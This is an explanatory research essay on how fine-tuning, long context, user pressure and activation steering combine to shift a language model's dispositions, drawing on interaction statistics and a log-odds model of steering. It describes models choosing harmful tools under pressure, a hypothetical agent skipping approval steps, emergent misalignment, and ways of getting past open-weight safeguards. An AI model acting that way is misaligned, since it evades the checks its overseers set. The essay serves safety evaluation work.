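# Whether training, context and user pressure add up in their effects on a language model's dispositions

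## What is being combined, and why does it matter whether the effects add?

Developers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, for bad behaviour before release, and they usually vary one condition at a time. Suppose a bank licenses such a model, trains it further on several thousand of its own support conversations, and runs it as an agent, meaning that software carries out the actions the model writes. The agent has spent six hours moving customer records between two databases, and its input holds hundreds of pages of logs and error messages. An employee then tells it, for the fifth time, to skip the approval step. The developer had tested a further-trained version on short questions, the original model on long tasks, and the original model against insistent users. Those tests all went well, but nobody had tested a further-trained model on a long task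 with an insistent user.

How the influences combine determines how much the bank can learn from the separate tests. Microsoft (2026) warns that alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend, can be more fragile than teams assume once a customer adapts a model and users then put pressure on it. It advises teams to rerun safety tests whenever they adapt a model.

Published test reports mostly test these conditions separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has separate sections for single harmful requests, longer conversations, malicious use of agents, hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads, and the model's internals. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in conversations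 of several turns. Anthropic did combine two conditions in one place, and found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that an application puts before a conversation, improved results for both single requests and longer conversations. Unless otherwise stated, though, the tests used the final version of the model as Anthropic built it, and further training by a customer would produce a different model.

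### Dispositions and capabilities

The bank is worried about a disposition, meaning how likely the model is to behave in a given way in given circumstances. This differs from a capability, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon and still refuse every time. Most researchers call a disposition a "propensity", and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that the European Union's code of practice for AI uses that word too.

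Capabilities and dispositions call for different measurements. More capability is normally better, whereas too much or too little caution can both spoil a task. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and a model should produce the wanted answer only if its level falls between them. Researchers move a model along the scale by changing its system prompt. The level they measure thus depends on both the model and the text it has just been given, so a description of a disposition is incomplete without its circumstances. Dispositions also cannot be observed directly, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats them as something to infer from behaviour across many prompts, contexts and interaction histories.

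An experiment can separate disposition from skill by making skill irrelevant. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models two tools that would do the same job, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the consequences of the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and recorded which tool the model chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing the harmful tool reached 79.0%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent name, although its function and the warning stayed the same. Because the safe tool never worked, these figures would overstate how often the same models misbehave in ordinary work. Each of the 979 scenarios was paired with six kinds of pressure, one at a time, making 5,874 tasks.

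### Four kinds of pressure and their units

Anything that shifts a disposition towards the unwanted behaviour counts here as a pressure. There are four kinds.

| Pressure | What it changes | Usual unit | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Examples or update steps | Developers' and customers' fine-tuning |
| Context | The input | Shots (worked examples) or tokens | Long documents, long tasks |
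| User messages | The input | Attempts or turns | Any conversation |
| Activation steering | The activations, while the model runs | Size of the added vector | Mostly laboratories |

Weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and it adjusts the weights in steps, with one batch of examples per step. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a typical run of 43 steps, using 5,400 examples of computer code in batches of 128. Training on code can also change what a model writes about other subjects. Given the same text to complete, a version of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 that had trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a version that had trained on code with security holes wrote of hunting people down with a gun. Broad bad behaviour that results from training on narrow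 bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The paper also cites a finding by Rim and colleagues that benign fine-tuning alone raised harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every word.

Researchers can also measure how far the weights have moved. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a region around the safe weights θ where the attack success rate stays low. The rate after moving a distance α in a direction d is S(θ + αd), and it jumps at the edge of the basin with little gradual rise beforehand as a warning. The paper averages over 100 random directions, but fine-tuning does not move weights in a random direction. The average may therefore make a model look safer than it is if a customer's data would move the weights toward the nearest edge.

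Context is all the text a model reads before answering. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when someone clears the text. Experimenters measure it in shots, which are worked examples in the input, or in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tests tend to use far less context than working agents receive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a typical test question with an invented but realistic input for an agent. In the test question, the model reads in a few sentences that it faces replacement tomorrow and could copy itself. In the agent's input, the same news is one line of a cheerful email, among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a file listing. The two accept that it is still an open empirical question whether answers to the short version predict behavior in the long one.

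A user's messages are part of the context, but they merit separate treatment because the user chooses them with an aim, often in response to the last refusal, and because user pressure can be counted in either turns or attempts. Each turn adds to the same conversation, so a fifth demand follows four earlier ones, whereas each attempt starts a new conversation. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the model's disposition hasn't changed. A count of attempts therefore mixes the strength of the pressure with the number of chances it had to succeed.

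Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model runs, rather than its weights or the text it reads. An experimenter adds a chosen vector to these numbers to strengthen or weaken a trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found hallucination, deception and power seeking among the easiest behaviours to amplify; the hallucination score rose by 60 points. Steering too strongly made the output incoherent. How widely a vector separated examples with a trait from examples without it did not predict how well it steered, and its direction mattered much more than its length. Doubling the strength of one vector is therefore a meaningful step, but using the same strength for two different vectors need not mean giving the same dose.

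Steering is mostly a laboratory tool, useful because an experimenter can finely adjust its strength without changing the input. It requires access to the model's activations, which chat users lack but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists activation engineering, along with fine-tuning and jailbreaks, among the ways people get past the safeguards of open-weight models. Anthropic also came close to using steering in a product. It announced with Claude Fable 5 that it would steer the model away from helping to build frontier AI on a narrow set of requests, without telling the user. It reversed course within 48 hours after an outcry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Training, context and user pressure need no special arrangement, and the bank's agent was exposed to all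 three in one afternoon.

These units can't be converted into one another, so nobody can say how many shots equal 43 training steps. The pressures also change behaviour in different ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares ways of optimising a model's behaviour, observes that a prompt can move many outputs together through one shared instruction, while changes to the weights can redistribute behaviour in many more ways but may need a lot of feedback to find a particular change. The pressures can still be measured by the same outcome, because an experimenter can apply any of them and record how often the bad behaviour occurs, as a plain rate or on another scale such as log-odds.

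### Elicitation distance and the safety case

With an outcome in hand, one can ask how much of a pressure it takes. The elicitation distance is the least amount of one kind of pressure that brings out the unwanted behaviour when it acts alone. In symbols, for an amount x of one pressure and a chosen rate τ,

d = min { x : P(bad behaviour | x, no other pressure) ≥ τ }.

If the rate at which an agent skips approvals first reaches 5% when its context holds 200 bad examples, its distance for that pressure is 200 shots at τ = 5%. This number depends on the threshold and the set of tasks. The condition after the bar requires that no other pressure is present, which was not the case that afternoon at the bank.

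A developer might offer such a number in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A long elicitation distance is attractive as evidence because it resembles the result of an engineer's load test. If it takes 200 bad examples to corrupt the agent and normal work supplies three, the safety margin seems large.

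Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which described its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose. One model misbehaved, but inconsistently across settings. Models that had learned to lie about certain subjects admitted it when pressed. Researchers had to add intensive adversarial training to keep another from readily confessing a hidden objective. Anthropic took the difficulty of this work as some evidence that small deviations from its normal training are unlikely to yield coherent or subtle misalignment. This is an unquantified claim about how far training pressure moves a model, and it rests mainly on older and less capable models. Anthropic treated it as one of several lines of evidence. It called its case against misalignment that appears only in particular contexts somewhat weaker, because untested scenarios might bring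 out new forms. METR (2026), an outside evaluator that reviewed the report, disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

Pressure from users can be measured in hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which paid testers try to get past a system's safeguards and the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer evaluates account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results volatile, and then increases each tester's total time by the delay a ban would cause. This assumes that the effects of the safeguards add, which is sensible if replacing an account takes the same time whatever else the person is doing. The assumption would fail if the same trick helped someone get past both the bans and the other safeguards.

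Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that too many AI safety cases argue, after development is over, that a model does nothing bad in tests. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a safety case should follow a system until it is retired. This matters when the bank trains the model further, because that training comes after the release decision and changes the model that the safety case described. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

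### What the joint effect could be

Suppose the bank's agent skips the approval step in 1% of runs under no pressure, in 3% after the bank's fine-tuning alone, and in 4% with a long context alone. If the effects add in percentage points, the agent will skip the step in 6% of runs when both are present, and the developer can calculate the combined risk from separate tests. Adding the effects on another scale would predict a different figure, so a claim that they are additive needs to specify the scale.

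One pressure may instead make the other redundant. The joint rate then stays near 4%, perhaps because both act on the same weakness and the context has already exposed it. Adding the effects measured in separate tests would overestimate the joint rate.

One pressure may also weaken another, leaving the joint rate at 2%. A lower rate does not necessarily mean that the agent's disposition has improved. For example, steering strong enough to garble the output would stop an agent from skipping approvals because it could no longer write a working command.

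The remaining possibility is that a pressure may work only if another is present, which is the most troubling case for a developer who tests one condition at a time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an example in models trained on insecure code under a system prompt that cast them as malicious, a technique that reduces emergent misalignment in standard tests. Innocent system prompts, such as an instruction to be direct and honest, still brought out substantial misalignment in these models. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A developer who measured an elicitation distance for those prompts on the original model would therefore have found no amount that worked. The order can also be reversed, so that a model passes its input tests and misbehaves only after a further update to its weights. For this reason, Bakman and colleagues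 (2026) argue that certification must look beyond inputs and outputs to the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update.

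## On which scale could the effects add?

Adding percentage points gave a joint rate of 6% for the bank's agent. Multiplying gives 12% instead, because fine-tuning alone had tripled the 1% baseline and the long context alone had quadrupled it. Both calculations treat the pressures as having no influence on each other, and testing one pressure at a time can't show which is right.

Statisticians say that two factors interact when their effects are not additive. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) point out in *Interpretation of Interaction* that, for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, additivity concerns some function of the probability. Anyone who calls two pressures additive has therefore chosen a function, often without noticing. People usually choose percentage points simply because test results come in percentages.

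### Odds, log-odds and the interaction contrast

The probability p of a behaviour is the share of runs in which it occurs. The odds are p/(1 − p), the number of runs with the behaviour for every run without it, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They can take any value, and they equal zero at a probability of 50%. Multiplying the odds by ten always adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, but how much it changes the probability depends on the starting probability.

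An experiment with two pressures, each either on or off, has four cells. Its interaction contrast is

(both − first only) − (second only − neither),

which is the effect of the second pressure when the first is present, minus its effect when the first is absent. With probabilities in the four places, this is what VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call the standard interaction contrast on the additive scale. A contrast of zero means that the effects add in percentage points. To check another scale, one converts the four rates first, for example to log-odds, and then subtracts in the same way.

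Now suppose each of two pressures multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by ten, whether or not the other is present. The table shows their effects from a low and a high baseline.

| | Rate, low baseline | Log-odds | Rate, high baseline | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 0.1% | −6.9 | 50% | 0 |
| Either one alone | 1.0% | −4.6 | 90.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 9.1% | −2.3 | 99.0% | 4.6 |

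From the low baseline, adding the effects in percentage points predicts a joint rate of 1.9%. Treating the pressures as independent chances of failure, with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), predicts 2.0%, but this counts the baseline twice, and removing the extra count gives 1.9% again. The true joint rate is nearly five times as high, a contrast of +7.2 points, so a developer looking at the percentages would report a dangerous synergy.

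From the high baseline, adding percentage points predicts 132%, which is impossible. The contrast is −32.8 points, and the same developer would report that the second pressure had almost nothing left to add. Independent chances predict 99.2%, which is close to the actual rate, but almost any sensible formula would be close near the ceiling. In log-odds the contrast is zero from both baselines, because the mechanism never changed. The second pressure adds 8.1 points on top of the first from either baseline, but alone it adds 0.9 points from the low baseline and 40.9 from the high one.

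Real data can also give opposite answers on different scales. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The contrast is about +3 percentage points, so the two exposures together raised the risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Yet smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these ratios multiplied, both exposures together would raise the risk by a factor of a little over 52, but the actual factor was only 40.9. The shortfall is nearly the same for odds. VanderWeele and Knol add that when both factors have some effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Reporting that two pressures "interact" without naming a scale therefore means little more than that both have an effect.

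### Independent chances and equivalent doses

Pharmacologists faced this problem early in the twentieth century, when they wanted to know whether a mixture of drugs was stronger than expected. They ended up with two standards for the expected strength.

Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, described poisons that act independently and in different ways. An insect survives the mixture only if it survives each poison, so the survival rates multiply, which gives the formula for independent chances above. Bliss saw that the mixture kills fewer insects if the same individuals are susceptible to both poisons. Suppose, similarly, that two pressures on a language model each succeed on 1% of requests. Together they succeed on about 2% if their successes are unrelated, but only 1% if they succeed on exactly the same requests, even though neither pressure has weakened the other.

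The other standard came from Siegfried Loewe, who worked with doses instead of effects. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, trace it to a paper of 1926 and to an equation that Loewe published two years later. Two drugs are additive in Loewe's sense if a portion of one can replace an equivalent portion of the other without changing the effect. Let A be the dose of one drug that produces a chosen effect alone, and B the dose of the other that does the same. Then every mixture of doses a and b for which

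a/A + b/B = 1

should produce that effect too. On a graph with one dose on each axis, the curve through all the pairs of doses with equal effect is an isobole, and under Loewe additivity it is a straight line from A to B.

For language models, A and B are elicitation distances. Suppose that either 200 bad examples in the context or 40 steps of bad fine-tuning would alone bring the agent to a 5% rate of skipping approvals. Under Loewe additivity, 100 examples after 20 steps would also produce that rate, as would 50 examples after 30 steps. If 60 examples after 12 steps were enough, the isobole would bend towards the origin and the combination would be synergistic. If it took 150 examples after 30 steps, the isobole would bend outwards and the combination would be antagonistic.

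This method converts between shots and training steps by comparing their effects. At the 5% level, one step is equivalent to five shots. The ratio may be different at the 50% level, or may not exist. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* notes that Loewe's equation covers only effects that each drug can produce alone. If no number of bad examples took the agent past 30%, the equation would have no dose A for a 50% rate.

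The two standards disagree most plainly when someone combines a drug with itself, a thought experiment that pharmacologists call the sham experiment. Suppose 50 bad examples multiply the odds by ten, and 50 more do so again. From a 0.1% baseline, 50 examples give 1.0% and 100 give 9.1%. Bliss's formula, applied to the two batches as if they were different pressures, predicts only 2.0%, so the 9.1% would count as synergy even though both batches are the same kind of example. Loewe's equation avoids this because it treats the two batches as a single dose of 100.

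Some pharmacologists prefer Loewe's standard everywhere because of the sham experiment. Nyhoegen and colleagues disagree, because Bliss's formula was meant for drugs that act on different targets and Loewe's for drugs that share one. They cite simulations by Baeder and colleagues in which each standard, with Bliss's restated in terms of kill rates, predicted the joint effect in its own setting. Their reading of the history is fair, but it helps less with a language model, because nobody can yet look up whether fine-tuning and a long context act on the same target. Inferring this from how well a standard fits is also risky. According to the review *Drug Combinations*, Loewe concluded that statistical methods cannot distinguish between the mechanisms by which the components of a mixture interact.

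Additivity in log-odds is a third standard. It agrees with Loewe's only if every further shot and every further training step adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which makes the isoboles straight. Diminishing returns bend them inwards. Suppose that 200 shots raise the log-odds by 3 and the first 100 raise them by 2, and that 40 training steps and the first 20 do the same. Combining half of each dose then raises the log-odds by 4, but Loewe's equation predicts a rise of only 3. The combination therefore counts as synergistic under Loewe's test, although the effects add in log-odds. Nyhoegen and colleagues describe how Wilhelm Frei distinguished adding doses from adding effects more than a decade before Loewe's first paper on the subject, and how Loewe later accepted that drugs whose effects add could look synergistic or antagonistic on an isobole graph.

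A good fit at one combination of doses doesn't guarantee a good fit at others, either. Bliss tested mixtures of two insecticides, pyrethrin and rotenone, on houseflies. A mixture with nearly four units of pyrethrin to one of rotenone, in units of equal toxicity, was about as toxic as expected if one could replace the other, but a mixture with about equal parts was significantly more toxic than expected.

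### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

An interaction may come from the choice of measurement alone. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain why in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, using an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Raising a car's speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes on a 100 km journey, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14 minutes.

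Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall fell faster in one condition than in the other, and drew four possible curves linking the quality of a stored memory to the chance of recalling it. The difference in forgetting remained under two of the curves, disappeared under another and reversed under the last. An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps the results in the same order makes the effects add. Loftus showed that, with two levels of each factor, the only interactions that cannot be removed are those that cross over, meaning that the order of one factor's levels depends on the other factor. Knowing that the true curve is S-shaped, like the curve from log-odds to probability, does not help without knowing its exact form.

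In the bank example, where the rate is 3% with fine-tuning alone and 4% with the context alone, the interaction is removable if the joint rate is above 4%. Joint rates of 6%, 11% and 40% would each be additive on some scale, with 11% being the additive rate on the log-odds scale. If the joint rate were 2%, no scale would make the effects additive. The long context would raise the original model's rate from 1% to 4% but lower the fine-tuned model's from 3% to 2%, and changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall. Berrington de González and Cox cite a real case of such a reversal in medicine, from a British study of one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women of normal weight, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not, while among obese women, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk.

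A joint rate of exactly 4% lies on the border, because fine-tuning then has no effect once the context is long. The case that would worry the bank most, in which the two pressures have an effect together but neither has any alone, also lies on the border. In theory, no rescaling can remove an effect that is present in only one of the four cells, because equal rates stay equal on every scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable", because they depend on an exact equality that an experiment can hardly establish, especially when results are close to a floor or a ceiling.

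This matters a great deal for safety tests, where most rates are close to zero. In the low-baseline example, the effects add exactly in log-odds. If a developer makes 50 runs in each cell, there is about a 35% chance of seeing no failures in any of the three cells without the full combination, while the cell with both pressures will produce four or five on average. The failure would then seem to need both pressures, even though each alone multiplies the odds by ten. Converting the results to log-odds would not fix this, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. The innocent system prompts that brought out misalignment only in models trained on insecure code may have an effect that truly needs both the prompt and the training, but that conclusion depends on how strong the evidence is that the rate is otherwise zero.

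Experiments with three or more levels of each pressure can do better. Loftus gives an invented table of results in which nothing crosses over and which still has no additive scale. With training and context as the two factors, it looks like this:

| | Short context | Medium context | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy training | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Moderate training | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Light training | 10% | 35% | 55% |

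No scale can make the effects add for these rates. If one did, heavy training plus medium context (70%) would have a larger total effect than moderate training plus long context (65%), and moderate training plus short context (45%) would have a larger total effect than light training plus medium context (35%). When these two inequalities are added, moderate training and medium context appear on both sides and cancel, so heavy training plus short context must have a larger total effect than light training plus long context. But the rate is 50% for the former and 55% for the latter. Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation.

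Researchers often overlook this. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave 100 psychology students and staff three invented results to interpret, and only four recognised that the interaction in one of them was removable. They also found 66 significant interactions in a year's issues of one journal, and could class four as nonremovable. It would still be wrong to ignore the other 62. Berrington de González and Cox warn that people who accept only reversals as real interactions will miss important ones, and a joint failure rate of 40% would be serious for the bank even if the effects added on some obscure scale.

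### Log-odds for mechanism, probability for harm

The choice of scale should depend on the question, and log-odds are the best starting point for questions about how pressures act inside a model. When a language model chooses between two possible next words, it computes a score for each, and at the standard sampling setting the log-odds of one word over the other equal the difference between their scores. An influence that shifts this difference by a fixed amount, regardless of other influences, therefore adds in log-odds but not in percentage points. Researchers who fitted a joint model of context and steering to measured behaviour also used log-odds.

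This is a reason to try log-odds first, but the effects may not add on that scale, because skipping an approval takes many words and a measured rate is an average over many tasks. Suppose that only one task in ten could ever tempt the agent, that it fails on 1% of those under no pressure, and that each pressure multiplies the odds of failure on those tasks by ten. Over all tasks, the failure rate is 0.1% with neither pressure, 0.9% with either one alone and 5.0% with both. Adding the two changes in the log-odds of the overall rate predicts 7.9% with both. A developer would conclude that each pressure weakened the other's effect, though this happened on no task. Running the same tasks in all four conditions and analysing each task separately would avoid the mistake.

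Probability is the right scale for expected harm, because harm depends on how many runs fail. In the low-baseline example, removing one pressure prevents about 9 failures per thousand runs if it was acting alone and about 81 if the other was also present, although the change in log-odds is the same in both cases. A developer who can protect only some deployments should therefore start with those that face both pressures. If half of all runs fail even without either pressure, the developer should instead start with deployments that face only one, because removing it prevents about 409 failures per thousand runs, compared with about 81 when the other is also present.

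Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours the additive scale for assessing interaction, partly because of its importance for public health. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first.

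A developer who has measured an effect in log-odds therefore still needs the deployment's baseline failure rate to convert it into a number of extra failures. If two pressures together multiply the odds of failure by 100, they cause about one extra failure in 10,000 runs when the baseline is one in a million, and about 4,900 when it is one in two.

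## Do context and steering add?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that two pressures add. The researchers filled a model's context with examples of a bad persona, steered the same model towards that persona, and tested every combination of the two. The effects added in log-odds closely enough that an equation with four fitted parameters predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit.

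### Examples as evidence

The equation comes from treating a model's behaviour as if Bayesian inference produced it. Let c be a concept, such as "this assistant is a psychopath", let c′ be its complement, meaning any other way of answering, and let x be the context. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds of c after x:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

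The ratio p(c)/p(c′) is the prior odds, which describe how likely the concept was before any context. The ratio p(x|c)/p(x|c′) is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better c accounts for the text than c′ does. Writing o for the odds on the left and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log o = log prior odds + log Bayes factor.

If one pressure changes only the prior odds and another changes only the Bayes factor, their effects must add in log-odds. The claim that steering changes only the prior odds, and examples only the Bayes factor, needs evidence.

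Suppose that the context holds N examples, each answered as a psychopath would answer. Every example fits c and conflicts with c′, so if they all counted equally, the log Bayes factor would grow in proportion to N. In practice later examples count for less, and earlier work on many-shot prompts found that the decline follows a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A is the contribution of a single first example and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the contributions shrink. Their sum is approximately

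A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1−α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

with γ standing for A/(1−α). At α = 0.5, a model needs four times as many examples to get twice the evidence.

### Steering as a change in the prior

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. An activation vector v is then a weighted sum of concept directions, v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, where each weight β is the amount of that concept present and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another. If this is right, a simple linear formula can read the log-odds of a concept with direction d from the activations:

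log o = k(d·v) + constant,

where k is a scaling factor. Steering with strength m replaces v with v + m·d. The log-odds then rise by k·m·‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d, or by a·m if a stands for k‖d‖². The original vector v has dropped out of this expression, so a given dose of steering adds the same amount whatever the model has just read. That is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior.

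Writing b for the log prior odds of the unsteered model gives the full equation:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The probability of an answer that matches the persona is p = σ(log o), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds back into a probability. (An intermediate formula in the paper has −log o inside the sigmoid, which would make examples of psychopathy reduce psychopathic answers. The final equation has the right sign.)

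Additivity means that no term contains both m and N. This could easily have been false. If steering worked like extra examples, for instance, it would be added to N inside the power, and its effect would shrink as the context grew. Instead, a given dose of steering changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the number of examples it can replace depends on how many there already are.

### How steering changes the number of examples needed

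The model is as likely as not to give the persona's answer when log o = 0. Setting the equation to zero and solving for N takes three steps:

a·m + b + γN^(1−α) = 0

N^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)/γ

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

N*, the crossover point, is the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely answer. The formula applies only while a·m + b is negative, because once steering pushes that sum above zero, the persona is already more likely without any examples.

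In an invented model with a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at N* = (6 − m)² examples. That is 36 examples without steering, and 25, 16 and 9 at steering strengths of 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the model's rate of bad answers for each combination of example count and steering strength.

| Examples | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
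| 9 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Nine in-context examples alone give a rate of 4.7%, and so does a steering strength of 3 alone. Together they give 50%, which is the rate expected if their effects add in log-odds.

Loewe's test would find synergy here because the examples have diminishing returns. A steering strength of 3 is half of what would be enough alone, so under Loewe additivity it should still take 18 examples to reach the crossover, but it takes only 9. The saving depends heavily on α. If α were 0.75, the same steering would cut the number of examples needed to a sixteenth of its unsteered value instead of a quarter. Steering away from the persona would raise the crossover in the invented model to 49 examples at a strength of −1 and 64 at −2.

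The same table shows why additive effects can produce sudden changes in behaviour. The sigmoid is almost flat at low probabilities and steepest at 50%. A small step in log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the step, so the same step moves the rate about a hundred times as far at 50% as at 0.25%. Raising the steering strength from 2 to 3 adds 2.9 percentage points with no examples in the context, 23.1 points with nine, and 7.2 points with 36. Someone who increased the steering strength on a short prompt would see very little change and might reasonably conclude that the steering was weak.

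Bigelow and colleagues call the regions on either side of the crossover "phases", but the equation changes smoothly from one to the other. Without steering, the invented model rises from about 5% to about 95% as the number of examples grows from 9 to 81. The rise looks more abrupt on the logarithmic axis that researchers often use for the number of examples.

### What the experiment measured

The main experiment used five sets of 1,000 questions, each set built around one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that had only learned to say yes would score 50%. The examples in the context were questions of the same kind, laid out as a conversation in which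 the assistant had given the persona's answers.

Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the models rarely adopt unprompted but adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so they could observe the whole curve. They made their steering vectors by contrastive activation addition, which subtracts the average activations for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) had used hundreds of contrasting pairs, because a vector from a single pair is noisier. Bigelow and colleagues used preliminary tests to choose the one layer of each model where steering worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main model, with about 8 billion weights, this was layer 12.

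The experiment tested every combination of 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and a range of steering strengths in both directions. For each combination, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer. Because they measured probabilities directly, they could detect a rate of 0.1% without thousands of runs, which avoids the problem of combinations with no observed failures. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona, using 725 averages from 29 steering strengths.

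They checked the fit with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the steering strengths into ten blocks of three neighbouring values (one block had only two) and predicted the results for each block from the equation fitted to the other nine. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged r = 0.98 across the five personas, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. For the crossover points it was 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results. The correlations were 0.98 for rates and 0.91 for crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B.

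These are strong results, but a correlation is a fairly weak test of additivity. Much of the data lies on a plateau near 100%, where almost any rising curve would fit, and most of the missing blocks had measured neighbours on both sides. The crossover results are more informative because they cover the steep middle of the curve, but the correlation would be just as high if every predicted crossover were twice the true one. A stricter test would add a term containing both m and N to the equation and measure how far its coefficient is from zero.

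### How far the result extends

Bigelow and colleagues also ran some tests beyond small models and unpopular personas. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for rates was again 0.98, and the model took up the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 in a task where the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". That task had three possible answers, but the steering was still between two alternatives, the normal labels and the swapped ones. Bigelow and colleagues list as limitations that they studied only binary concepts and used only one steering method.

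Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, so the results for that model provide little evidence about additivity. The model may represent the persona nonlinearly or not distinctly at all, or the method may have produced a poor vector. The equation also holds only for moderate steering, because at large strengths the effect breaks down and the answers drift towards chance.

The fits also use averages, and Bigelow and colleagues say that the equation describes averages better than it describes the raw data. This matters to a developer who cares about one particular request. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors made with seven kinds of prompt and found that their average effects were similar, but that effects varied widely between individual samples with every kind of prompt. A steering strength that adds 2 to the log-odds on average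 may add much more on some questions and lower the log-odds on others.

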